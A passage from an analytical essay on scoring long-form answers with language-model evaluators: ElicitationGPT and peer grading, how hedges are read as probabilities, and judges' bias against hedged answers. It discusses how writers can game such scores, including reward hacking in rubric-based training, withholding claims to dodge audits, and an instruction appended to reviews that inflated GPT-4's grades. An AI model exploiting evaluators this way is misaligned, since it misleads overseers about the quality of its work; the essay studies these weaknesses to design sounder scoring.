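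Asking the language model for a prior would avoid the need for a set of similar cases, but Wu and Hartline partly blame an inaccurate GPT prior for the weak results of another team's concurrent text-scoring system. A model's own expectations may also affect how it reads a hedge, and counting similar cases cannot prevent this.

### Claims that cannot change the score

A blind spot is a claim or feature of the answer that cannot change its score, and any claim missing from the list is one. Suppose the list for the man with the cough covers pneumonia, a clot and tuberculosis, but not drug allergies. The answer scores the same whether the writer says the man tolerates penicillin, says he is allergic to it, or doesn't mention it, even if the writer knows he is allergic.

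Lu and colleagues state that the system is still proper when the list of claims is bad, provided that the model reads the texts correctly on whatever claims the list contains. This is right but only weakly reassuring, because properness requires only that no other report has a higher expected score than an honest one. An unlisted claim meets that requirement trivially, since nothing written about it changes the score.

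Their procedure leaves rare errors off the list of claims. They prompt the model for 10 to 12 claims per assignment and instruct it to ignore any opinion it can't group with another. If only one submission has a particular error, a student may not gain credit for catching it or lose credit for denying it.

A claim on the list can also have no effect on the score. If every reference agrees with a claim, its prior is 1 and the outcome is always "true", so the V-shaped score gives 0.5 to "yes", "no" and silence. This happens to the first claim in the worked example above, once the eighth review's silence counts as agreement. When a reference is silent, Lu and colleagues average the student's score over the prior instead of assuming agreement. Under the V-shaped score, every report again gets 0.5, so what the student says about a point the instructor didn't mention doesn't change the score.

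Evidence about missing claims also comes from training with rubrics, in which a model judge marks an answer against a list of criteria. A rubric is not a proper scoring rule, but it too scores only what someone chose to include. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analysed collections of rubrics in which 90.2% of the measure went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something and 8.6% to criteria that reward it for avoiding something. The paper's explanation is that one can list the facts an answer should include, but hardly all the ways it could mislead. After training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second.

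*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested medical models on criteria that practising clinicians had written and that training had not used. One criterion was whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in the text. Under one common way of combining the criteria, training raised the score on the criteria it used, while the score on the held-out ones fell below that of the untrained model. This happened even though a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied both sets of criteria. Because a model did the scoring, the result doesn't show how clinicians would have judged the answers.

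A lenient judge can be enough to let omissions go unpenalized. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges that accept a generic statement where the criterion calls for specific information, so an answer that omits the information earns the same credit as one that supplies it.

An obvious fix is to add a criterion that covers everything the answer says. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes a baseline method that adds two general criteria to every rubric, requiring each part of the answer to be necessary and each claim to be correct and supported. The answer could then lose points for a false statement about penicillin, if the evaluator can recognise it as false without a reference answer. It would still lose no points for leaving out the allergy.

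Drawing the whole list from the answer has the same weakness, and it can also give the writer a reason to say less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied this incentive in a setting where they could measure the truth. A model answers a question and then reports, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question influenced its answer. A verifier can check a part by replacing it several times and counting how often the answer changes. Because each check requires running the model several times, the verifier mostly checks the parts that the model rated as important.

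The score for each checked part is minus the squared distance between the report and the measured influence, and an unchecked part scores zero. Suppose a part has a true influence of 0.5. An estimate from three replacements is noisy, so an honest report of 0.5 still loses 0.083 on average when the verifier checks it. A report of 0 makes a check less likely. Although the quadratic score is strictly proper, the writer can avoid it by reporting 0 for every part, because the verifier then checks nothing and every part scores zero.

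Zhang and colleagues calculated that a perfectly score-maximising agent would report the influence of 63.1% of the parts truthfully and report zero for the rest. When they added a bonus for each part that the agent reported and the verifier checked, the agent claimed an influence of about 0.39 for parts that had none. Choosing a tenth of the checks without looking at the report raised truthful reporting to about 98% without adding any checks, and choosing all of them that way raised it to 100%.

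Five commercial language models followed the same incentives when the researchers showed them the expected score of each option, but they adapted much less when given only a description of the rules. The danger is therefore greater for a writer that has learned from its scores than for one that only knows the rules.

An evaluator can apply the same remedy to written answers by checking what the answer asserts and also scoring a set of claims fixed in advance, so that the writer can't avoid a hard question by not raising it. ElicitationGPT scores only claims fixed in advance, which prevents this evasion but doesn't penalize false statements that aren't among those claims.

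### Cheap claims and the filtering of topics

Some claims on the list are true and easy to score but hardly worth rewarding. A student can say that a submission is short or neatly laid out without following the proof. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) models this problem with two observations a reviewer can make about an item: one that takes effort and reveals its quality, and one that takes no effort, looks the same to every reviewer and is unrelated to quality. If a scoring system rewards both equally, a reviewer can report the effortless observation without assessing quality.

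ElicitationGPT has an optional filter for this purpose. The language model groups the claims into topics, and the system scores only the two topics with the most claims. Claims about the hypothesis, the base case and the induction step might form one topic, and claims about typos another. Wu and Hartline reason that a topic probably takes more work to assess if instructors make many different points about it.

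In one of the three classes, the filter raised the correlation between the system's ranking of students and the instructor's from 0.32 to 0.65. In the other two, the correlation hardly changed, going from 0.69 to 0.65 and from 0.62 to 0.63. Some of the benefit may be unrelated to easy claims, because the filter also limited the damage when the model summarised badly and listed the same topic several times under different names.

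The number of claims is also a crude guide to importance. In a medical note, ten findings from a chest X-ray would outnumber a single line about a penicillin allergy, and the filter could drop the allergy. Lu and colleagues replace the filter with learned weights. They choose a proper rule for each claim so that the total score is as close as possible to the instructor's mark. On one assignment, the learned score for "submission well-structured" barely depended on what the student reported, while claims about correctness counted for much more. This method reflects what instructors care about better than the filter does, but it also reproduces their oversights.

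Another version of ElicitationGPT scores only the claim on which the student's report implies the highest expected score. Li and colleagues show that this can reward effort far better than averaging when there are many claims and a forecaster is likely to learn the truth about only a few. But a student with one surprising and correct finding can be careless about everything else.

### What the two theorems guarantee

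Wu and Hartline's first theorem is the guarantee already mentioned, that with a perfect reader the system is proper for know-it-or-not beliefs, provided the writer knows the prior. This follows because a perfect reader passes the review's exact content to a scoring rule that is proper.

The table for the V-shaped score confirms this. A student who knows that there is a gap gets 1 for "yes", 0.5 for silence and 0 for "no". A student who knows that there isn't one gets 0.625 for "no", 0.5 for silence and 0.375 for "yes". A student who knows nothing expects 0.5 from any report, so honesty is optimal, but so is bluffing. The theorem concerns the student's beliefs about what the instructor will write, so a student who spots a real error that the instructor is sure to miss scores higher by not reporting it.

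The second theorem holds whatever mistakes the language model makes, but only for writers who haven't looked at the submission. Whatever they write, including instructions aimed at the evaluator, their expected score is no higher than the score for silence.

The proof depends on the order of events. The evaluator first reads the review and produces a set of marks, perhaps badly wrong ones. Chance then determines which of the instructor's reviews serves as the reference. The writer has no information about which it will be, so the probability of each outcome is the prior. When outcomes follow the prior, a proper rule gives no fixed set of marks a higher expected score than reporting the prior. Even if the writer tricks the evaluator into reading every text as "yes", that "yes" is worth 0.5.

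The guarantee disappears if the evaluator can see the particular reference while it reads the answer. Suppose a student who hasn't opened the homework writes, "The argument mostly works, though parts of it need more care." An evaluator looking for agreement might read this as "yes, there is a gap" when the instructor found one, and as "no" when the instructor didn't. If it does, the student's expected score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7, the same as for a student who reads the proof and is right every time. The scoring rule can't prevent this, because the evaluator's interpretation of the answer now depends on the outcome.

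The prompts that Wu and Hartline publish have this problem. The model sees summaries of the instructor's reviews, learns which review covers the same submission, and then has to say whether the student gives the same reasons as the instructor. The second theorem therefore does not cover the system these prompts implement.

The prompts also treat silence differently from the theory. If neither the student nor the instructor mentions a point, the model records a match. If only the instructor mentions it, the model records a difference. An honest omission is therefore not scored as a report of the prior, and a student who has nothing to say about the base case may do better to guess.

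Lu and colleagues restore the right order by showing their evaluator the student's review and the list of claims, but no reference. Della Penna's general design has a similar separation, with the outcome taken from evidence outside the scored report. However, Lu and colleagues tell the evaluator to avoid the verdict "Neither" whenever possible, so it may assign the student an opinion on a claim the review doesn't mention. With the right prior and the V-shaped score, this doesn't lower an uninformed student's average score. Under the quadratic score, reading silence as "yes" at a prior of 0.2 lowers it by 0.64.

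### Writers who know something

The second theorem doesn't help with writers who have looked at the case, and they are most of the writers we would want to hear from. Suppose a student finds a small gap and writes, "The induction step could be tighter." If the evaluator takes this as approval, the student gets 0. Writing "the induction step is wrong" would earn 1, so the student has an incentive to exaggerate despite knowing the truth.

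Lu and colleagues attribute a more hopeful result to Wu and Hartline. The system stays proper if the model misreads any given report less than half the time and its only errors are confusing "yes" with "no". Suppose a student knows that there is a gap and says so, and the model reads the statement correctly 60% of the time and as "no" 40% of the time. The student's expected score is 0.6, which is higher than the 0.5 for silence.

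The result fails if the evaluator can also misread silence. If the error rate for "yes" stays the same, but the evaluator reads silence correctly 60% of the time and as "yes" the other 40%, silence is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. A student who knows about the gap then does better not to mention it, even though every error rate is below one half, as the result requires.

An accurate evaluator makes this much less likely. If the evaluator reverses a clear "yes" only 5% of the time, silence wins only if the evaluator reads it as "yes" more than 90% of the time. That is very unlikely when the evaluator is free to answer "Neither". It is more plausible when the evaluator has been told to avoid that answer and the rest of the review is critical enough to suggest that the student disliked the proof.

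### The peer-grading study

Wu and Hartline tested ElicitationGPT with GPT-4 on two undergraduate algorithms classes and a graduate class in mechanism design, the study of rules and incentives. They ranked the students by their average review score over the term, then compared that ranking with one based on the instructor's marks for the reviews and another based on the students' overall grades. They did the same with the scores that GPT-4 gave directly.

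| Class | Students | Reviews | Filtered rule and instructor's marks | Direct GPT-4 and instructor's marks | Filtered rule and overall grades | Direct GPT-4 and overall grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 1 | 23 | 276 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Algorithms 2 | 24 | 240 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Mechanism design | 12 | 112 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

Direct scoring agreed better with the instructor in both algorithms classes. Wu and Hartline suggest that this is partly because the prompt gave GPT-4 the instructor's own marking scheme. The filtered rule agreed better in the mechanism design class. In all three classes, its scores also tracked overall grades more closely than direct scoring or the instructor's review marks did. The review marks had correlations of 0.55, 0.48 and 0.47 with overall grades.

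These numbers are encouraging, but the classes are small. With 12 students, two unrelated rankings often have a correlation of 0.3 in either direction, so the difference between 0.63 and 0.43 could easily be chance. The researchers also tried four rules on the same data, and the filtered rule was the most consistent, so its result is probably slightly inflated.

The language model's ability mattered more than the choice of rule. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, the filtered rule's correlation with the instructor's marks fell to 0.18 in the first algorithms class and 0.11 in the second. Wu and Hartline attribute this drop to the first step, where GPT-3.5 tended to split related claims into separate topics, which led the filter to keep the wrong ones.

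Averaging over a term also hides errors in individual scores. Lu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 models to score single reviews from the two algorithms classes, and found a rank correlation of 0.30 between the unfiltered V-shaped average and the instructor's marks. Their own rule, with weights learned from those marks, reached 0.62. A student graded on one review therefore has much less reason to trust the original system than the table suggests.

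Adding the instruction described earlier to the end of each review raised GPT-4's direct scores in all three classes. Wu and Hartline contrast this with the guarantee of their second theorem, but they report no test of this manipulation on ElicitationGPT, and the published prompts do not meet the theorem's conditions. Agreement with the instructor's ranking also does not show whether a plausible review by someone who never opened the homework would score well. Xu and colleagues test for that separately by having a model write reviews of papers from the abstracts alone.

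## Turning words into probabilities

ElicitationGPT recognises only agreement, disagreement and silence, so a writer who is 70% sure of pneumonia cannot express that degree of confidence. A system that rewards writers for distinguishing 70% confidence from certainty needs a probability for each claim. It can require the writer to state one, look up the writer's words in a fixed dictionary, or use a language model to estimate the probability the words express.

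### Numbers, dictionaries and free reading

Requiring numbers leaves the least room for misreading. Numbers are still slightly vague, because people round them. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review research on how people communicate uncertainty and explain that listeners usually treat a figure like 65% as approximate. This vagueness has little effect on the score. If a writer rounds to the nearest 5%, the reading is within 0.025 of the writer's belief, and the quadratic score falls by at most 0.0006.

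The objections to numbers mostly concern how people use and read them. According to Ulmer and colleagues, speakers tend to prefer words while listeners prefer numbers, although speakers lean towards numbers in medicine and intelligence analysis, where a misunderstanding can be dangerous. A number can also suggest more precision than the writer has, and readers who are uncomfortable with numbers may misinterpret it. A system that requires numbers can't score existing text that contains none.

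A dictionary lets the writer use words while fixing the probability each one stands for. Band and colleagues used a short one when they tested their trained model on biographies. They gave the evaluator, Claude 2, ten phrases with probabilities from an earlier study of human readers, ranging from "almost impossible" at 0.05 to "almost certain" at 0.95, and let it extrapolate to other phrases. If a system allowed only those ten, a writer who believed a claim at 0.85 would have to choose between "likely" or "probable", which both count as 0.75, and "almost certain", and would lose 0.01 either way. No other gap in the list is wider, so a writer with any belief between 0.05 and 0.95 loses at most 0.01 by using the nearest phrase.

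The choice of dictionary matters about as much. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) relies on a meta-analysis that averaged human readings of 35 expressions. It uses those averages both to choose hedges that fit a model's confidence and to judge how decisive the resulting text sounds. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several human studies into a table of 115 phrases. That table puts "likely" at 0.655, compared with 0.75 in the list Band and colleagues used. A writer who learned the word from one table and was scored with the other would lose about 0.009.

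Answers often contain more than one such phrase, so the system needs a rule for combining them. Duan and colleagues average all the phrases in an answer, because research suggests that human listeners settle on a middle value when a statement contains several. Averaging is reasonable for a short answer to one question, but in a medical note it would let a writer raise the probability assigned to one claim by expressing confidence about another. "Sure" has a value of 0.83 in their table, so a writer who calls pneumonia "likely" could raise its assigned probability from 0.655 to about 0.74 by adding "I am sure" to the advice about antibiotics.

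The third option is to let a model interpret the wording without a fixed dictionary. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick reads a sentence and estimates, from the speaker's perspective and considering the hedging words, how likely the statement is to be true. The model gave higher numbers to phrases such as "almost certain" than to "probably not" or "unlikely". This method can handle phrases that no dictionary lists and take the rest of the sentence into account. But the writer can't look up a phrase's number in advance, and the number may change from one sentence to the next.

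### What people hear

A dictionary or a model can give the right probability for a word only if people roughly agree on what the word means. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested 14 expressions by showing 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asking how probable the speaker thought the statement was. They chose statements that nobody could check, to limit the influence of participants' own opinions. Across the group, the most common answer rose steadily as the expressions became more confident, as in earlier studies.

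Individuals vary much more than this orderly pattern suggests. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and interpret "possible" to mean probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. An evaluator that returns one number for the word can match the average reader but will be wrong about many individual readers. If doctors' readings of a word have a standard deviation of 0.15, even an evaluator that returns their exact average will have a mean squared error of 0.0225 in predicting a randomly chosen doctor's reading.

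People also take the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event it describes is more common or has more severe consequences. In one experiment that Ulmer and colleagues describe, participants took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. A likely explanation is that speakers often soften bad news to be polite, and listeners correct for it.

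The reply about the man with the cough called a blood clot in the lung "possible but unlikely", and a doctor may take those words more seriously for a clot than for a sore throat. A dictionary assigns them the same number in both cases. A model reading freely could make the same adjustment as the doctor, but only by using what it knows about blood clots, which may also push its reading towards its own diagnosis.

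### How models read the same words

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*. They asked 19 models, from small open ones such as Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn 11 expressions of probability into numbers from 0 to 100. Each model did this ten times for each expression. They then compared the results with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people.

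On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did. They agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which the models read as about 51 on average and people as about 37. The models also disagreed most with one another on "possible", much as people do.

People and models read "possible" differently enough to matter to a writer. If the evaluator reads like the average model, a writer who believes a claim at 0.37 and calls it "possible" loses about 0.02. A writer who believes the claim at 0.50 can use the same word and lose almost nothing, even though the average person will take it to mean 0.37.

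The models also assign higher probabilities than people do to other expressions, including both "likely" and "unlikely". Petridis and colleagues found weak evidence that the shift is larger for negative words. The difference averaged 2.1 percentage points, and the statistical tests were borderline. The shift brings the models' probabilities for opposites closer to adding up to 100%. "Likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96% for the models and 85% for people. But an evaluator that has to predict how a doctor will interpret these words should reproduce the human numbers, even though they are less consistent.

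Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model converts between numbers and words consistently. They picked a number at random, asked the model for a word or phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase represents. On average, GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15.0 and Llama 3 8B by 27.7. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25, and four of the 19 models, all of them small, did worse.

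These errors worsen the score when one copy of a model writes and another copy reads. If the writer picks the phrase that seems natural for its belief, without trying to predict how it will be read, its average excess loss under the quadratic score is at least the square of the average error (0.002 for GPT-5.5 and 0.077 for Llama 3 8B). Part of the error is unavoidable, because a model that uses only 15 different values, as GPT-5.5 did, can't reproduce every number from 0 to 100. Neither the test nor the scores can detect a model that swaps "likely" and "unlikely" both when writing and when reading.

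Asking the evaluator to explain its answer made most models in this experiment more consistent from one attempt to the next, but it pushed the models' readings further apart from one another and did not remove the upward shift. In a few cases it made the readings worse. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale when it explained its answer and gave "impossible" 90%. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, instead estimated how likely someone would be to type the prompt.

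Petridis and colleagues used only one wording for each kind of prompt. The human studies behind their benchmark are decades old, so some of the gap between the models' averages and people's could reflect changes in how people use the words. The models also saw each expression on its own, without a speaker or topic, so the results describe how a model interprets the expressions in isolation better than how it interprets them in an answer.

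Duan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer science questions using phrases such as "likely", checked which answers were right, and fitted the value for each phrase that best predicted correctness. In their comparison of GPT-4o with people, "almost certain" has a value of 0.677 for the model and 0.92 for people. "Very likely" has a value of 0.355 for the model and 0.853 for people, and "likely" has values of zero and 0.655. A low value means that GPT-4o was often wrong when it used the phrase. It could still understand what other people mean by the phrase.

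An evaluator could still use fitted values like these as its dictionary. If the audience sees only the resulting number, this is an improvement, because fitted values better indicate whether an answer is right. On a set of school mathematics problems, Duan and colleagues measured how often a correct answer from GPT-4o would rank above a wrong one if answers were ranked only by how confident their wording was. The figure was 0.41 with the human table, which is worse than chance, and about 0.6 with fitted values.

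Fitted values can do harm if people read the prose. By the closest-reading result, a writer who gives a diagnosis a probability of 0.36 would score best by calling it "very likely", which the average person would take to mean 0.85. The table accurately described how GPT-4o used these words spontaneously, but a writer scored by the table has a reason to use its meanings instead of the ordinary ones.

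### When the evaluator has its own opinion

Belem and colleagues tested whether a model can report a speaker's confidence without mixing in its own. They repeated their experiment with 60 general-knowledge statements, some true and some false, that both people and models could be expected to recognise. A reader asked how likely Maria thinks it is that Lima is the capital of Peru should answer from her words, whether or not she is right.

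Seven of the ten models tested interpreted expressions of uncertainty much as people do. But the models' numbers depended systematically on whether the statement was true, considerably more than people's did. A model assigned the same phrase a higher probability when the model itself judged the statement true.

The paper opens with an informal example from June 2024, in which Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two nearly identical passages. In both, scientists judged something "probable". For the passage about human activity as the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. For the one about a supposed link between early vaccination and autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". The two headlines are inconsistent as reports of what the scientists said, though most readers will be glad that ChatGPT did not endorse the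 second claim.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Petridis and colleagues presented the words without statements, so their newer results can't show whether the bias has shrunk. There is other evidence that context affects the readings in ways it shouldn't. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human estimates for some English expressions but diverged from them when the prompt involved gendered roles or a Chinese context.

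A simple model shows what such a bias does to incentives. Let s be the probability that the writer's words state, and let π be the evaluator's own probability for the claim before it reads the answer. Unlike the prior that stands in for silence, this one affects claims that the answer does address. Suppose the evaluator's reading is

T = 0.6s + 0.4π.

The weights are invented, and the writer believes in pneumonia at 0.7.

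| Evaluator's prior | Reading of an honest "70%" | Excess loss of "70%" | Best statement | Reading of best statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.04 | "certain" | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | "70%" | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.0064 | about "57%" | 0.70 |

An evaluator that doubts the diagnosis makes "certain" the best statement, and one that expects it makes the writer feign doubt. Setting T equal to the belief p and solving for s gives the general rule

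s = p + ⅔(p − π),

with s limited to the range from 0 to 1. The writer does best to exaggerate its disagreement with the evaluator by two thirds. Only when the two already agree is the honest statement best, and that is when the answer has the least to tell anyone.

Because s is limited, no statement can produce a reading above 0.68 when the prior is 0.2. A writer who gives the diagnosis a probability of 0.7 and one who gives it 0.99 will both say "certain", and the second still loses about 0.10. The second writer may have noticed something on the X-ray that nearly settles the question, but the score can't fully reward it.

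All this assumes that the writer can guess the evaluator's prior. If the writer thinks that prior is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9, it should use the average, 0.55, and say "80%". Its uncertainty about the evaluator then worsens its score by another 0.02 on average, whatever it says.

The scoring rule should be applied to the probability the writer stated. An evaluator that combines the writer's report with its own knowledge scores the writer partly on the evaluator's beliefs. This error can be hard to notice, because a well-informed evaluator's blended readings may predict the truth better than the writer's statements do. Blending is sensible when the goal is to estimate the truth. For example, a doctor who has examined a patient should use those findings to estimate how likely pneumonia is, rather than simply adopt the number in a note.

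### Judges that mark down a hedge

In many systems the same model also decides whether the answer is right, and a hedge can influence that decision. The EMBER benchmark, introduced in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), tests for this. Its first part consists of 2,000 answers to factual questions, each with a reference answer. The researchers prepared three versions of every answer: one plain, one with a phrase of certainty such as "I am confident that", and one with a phrase of doubt such as "I'm not sure, but". They drew the phrases from those that language models use most often, and human annotators checked that the results sounded natural. All three versions have the same substance, so a judge asked only about correctness should give them the same verdict.

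Five judges took the test. These are the shares of answers they accepted as correct, for answers that GPT-4 had written.

| Judge | Correct answer, plain | Correct answer, hedged | Wrong answer, plain | Wrong answer, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
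| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Four of the five models accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong, when the answers contained a hedge. Phrases of certainty had much smaller effects. Larger models were generally more robust, but GPT-4o still rejected about a quarter of the correct answers that contained a hedge, even though it was given the reference answer.

How much this matters for a proper scoring rule depends on the judge. Suppose a writer believes its answer with probability 0.7. It can assert the answer outright, which the evaluator reads as 1, or hedge, which the evaluator correctly reads as 0.7. If the judge always decides correctly, the expected quadratic score is 0.70 for the assertion and 0.79 for the hedge. With GPT-4o's acceptance rates from the table, the scores are 0.70 and 0.73, so honesty still scores slightly higher. With Llama 3 8B's rates, they are 0.82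 and 0.66, so the writer does better by claiming certainty. The incentive changes because hedging makes the judge less likely to record the answer as true, even though the evaluator reads the hedge correctly.

The second part of EMBER asks judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. GPT-4o was more robust here. It chose the correct response 93.3% of the time when both were plain, 88.3% when only the correct one contained a hedge, and 96.2% when only the incorrect one did. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 77.0%, 46.8% and 94.1%.

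A more realistic test compared responses from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, where either, both or neither could be right. Llama 3 70B, which had been fairly robust on the factual questions, chose GPT-4o's response 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, it chose them only 22.8% of the time. A developer who relied on this judge would pick the weaker model because the stronger one hedged.

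Human judges did not share the bias on the factual questions. Nine people judged whether 100 answers were correct, with three people assigned to each version, and their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for confident ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. People do seem to penalise hedges when asked which answer they prefer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the human preference data that developers use to train models and found a bias against texts that express uncertainty. Model judges may have learned the bias from such data, which suggests asking them whether an answer is correct rather than how good it is.

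More recent work has found the same tendency in related tasks. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored job interviews and gave hedged answers an average of 2.610, compared with 3.276 for confident ones. Three methods for removing the bias narrowed the gap overall, but some models remained biased or became more biased.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) examines reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. The paper argues that a reward model should rank a confident correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. Every model tested scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it out by 22.6% on average. A correction based on the models' internal representations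 of uncertainty reduced the bias in every model. Interview scorers and reward models do a different job from EMBER's judges, which could check each answer against a reference, so these results can't show how much the performance of today's judges would drop on the original test.

The ranking in that paper matches the one a proper rule produces. Under the quadratic score, a claim stated at 0.7 gets 0.91 if true and 0.51 if false, between the 1 and 0 for a claim stated with certainty. However, the right order doesn't guarantee that the honest answer has the highest expected score. A reward model that gave the four answers 1, 0.6, 0.05 and 0 would preserve this order, but a writer who is 70% confident in the claim would expect 0.70 from the confident answer and about 0.44 from the hedged one.

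### Training a writer against a reader

Band and colleagues use the evaluator's readings in training. They call a model linguistically calibrated if a particular reader who relies on its text makes calibrated forecasts of the answers to related questions. The definition depends only on how the text affects that reader, so they don't have to decide what "fairly sure" means in general.

They began with trivia questions whose answers they knew. A language model turned each question into an open-ended request for a paragraph on the topic, and the writer, Llama 2 7B, answered it. The reader then received the paragraph and the original question and assigned probabilities to possible answers. The writer's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer.

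One test question was about the gene most commonly mutated in Tay-Sachs disease, which is HEXA. The trained model wrote that it put HEXA at 70% and another gene at 30%. If the reader took those figures at face value, the answer would earn ln 0.7, or about −0.36. Stating HEXA without hedging would earn 0, while stating the wrong gene without hedging would in principle earn minus infinity. Because the training system treats probabilities below 0.0001 as 0.0001, the wrong answer would actually earn about −9.2.

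Llama 2 7B rarely hedges usefully on its own, and the reward can't strengthen a behaviour that never occurs. Band and colleagues therefore first sampled eight paragraphs for each request and had Claude summarise them into one, with confidence statements that reflected how many of the eight contained each claim. They trained the writer to imitate these summaries before introducing the reward.

The reward also requires too many readings for people or a large commercial model to do, so the researchers trained a cheaper surrogate reader to imitate Claude's forecasts. One small model lists the possible answers that a paragraph mentions, and another estimates their probabilities one at a time.

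Because the surrogate estimates each probability separately, the probabilities need not add up to 1, and the scoring rule can then reward dishonesty. The log score depends only on the probability given to the right answer. If the writer can find a paragraph that makes the surrogate give 100% to every candidate, it gets the maximum reward of 0 no matter which one is right. Suppose the writer assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three answers. An honest paragraph has an expected reward of about −0.90, so confidently endorsing all three would score higher.

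Band and colleagues subtract a penalty, λ|1 − Z|, where Z is the sum of the surrogate's probabilities. They prove that the reward is strictly proper again if λ is greater than 1. The expected loss compared with an honest reading is at least

ln(1/Z) + λ|1 − Z|.

If Z is below 1, both terms are positive. If Z is above 1, the first term is negative, because inflating the probabilities raises the log score by as much as ln Z. But ln Z is smaller than Z − 1, so the penalty more than cancels the gain. If Z is 1, the reward reduces to the ordinary log score, which is strictly proper. The researchers set λ to 5. In the example, endorsing all three answers makes Z equal to 3 and incurs a 10-point penalty, far more than the 0.90 it gains.

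The proof concerns the surrogate's probabilities, and people may read the paragraphs differently, so Band and colleagues tested human readers separately. They compared their linguistically calibrated model with a version of Llama 2 7B that they had trained to give correct answers, without confidence statements. The readers made forecasts from the models' paragraphs about 1,008 trivia questions. Expected calibration error, the average gap between the readers' confidence and how often they were right, was 0.116 with the linguistically calibrated model and 0.404 with the other. Accuracy was about 60% with both, so the training made readers much better at knowing when to trust an answer without noticeably changing how often the answers were right.

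The gain carried over to new material, though less completely. On expert-written biomedical questions, with Claude as the reader, the calibration error was 0.342, compared with 0.620 for the other model. On biographies, which the model had not trained on, it was 0.266, compared with 0.601. Some of the improvement on biographies may come from vagueness, since Band and colleagues noticed that their models made more claims that were correct but imprecise. One biography left open whether its subject was born in Ireland or Scotland, but described it as "certain" that he had had a profound impact on Formula 1.

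The human test was also easier than it sounds. Most of the confidence statements that mattered were explicit percentages, which leave little to interpret. The researchers told the annotators to take the paragraphs literally and trained them on unambiguous examples. They also dropped five of the 15 annotators after their agreement with Claude fell sharply. The paper reports this agreement for judgements of whether an answer was correct, so dropping them did not necessarily favour people who understood hedges as Claude did, but it still makes the human readings a less independent check. Even after this selection, the correlation between human and Claude readings of the trained model's confidence was 0.63.

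The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a proper score can teach a model to put useful probabilities into long answers, even when a small learned reader interprets the text for scoring. It is much weaker evidence about words like "possible". Other research on stated confidence leaves a similar gap. Ulmer and colleagues reviewed 53 papers and found that most used only numbers. The two designs from 2025 described earlier, LoVeC and the forecasting system that scores a short phrase with a probability, also train the writer to give an explicit number, so they avoid the problem of interpreting hedges.

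Band and colleagues also told both human and model readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer. They wanted to study people who depend heavily on the model, and the instruction isolates what the text contributes. But Belem and colleagues found that models do let such knowledge affect their reading. The surrogate may not have learned to follow the instruction, and a real doctor might not follow it either. If a doctor with a prior of 0.2 combined that prior with the text according to the formula above, an honest "70%" would leave that doctor at 0.50, so training the writer against such a reader would teach it to say "certain".

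## Deciding which claims are true

When a scoring rule uses a model's verdict as the outcome, the writer does best by predicting that verdict. How much this prediction differs from the writer's own belief about the claim depends on the model's errors.

### Forecasting the verdict

Let e1 be the probability that the evaluator rejects a true claim, and e0 its false-positive rate, the probability that it accepts a false one. A writer who believes a claim with probability p expects the evaluator to accept it with probability

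v = (1 − e1)p + e0(1 − p).

The score depends only on the report and the verdict, so a strictly proper rule makes v, rather than p, the best report. With p = 0.8, e1 = 0.3 and e0 = 0.05, v = 0.56 + 0.01 = 0.57. An honest report of 0.8 would lose an expected (0.8 − 0.57)², or about 0.053, relative to reporting v.

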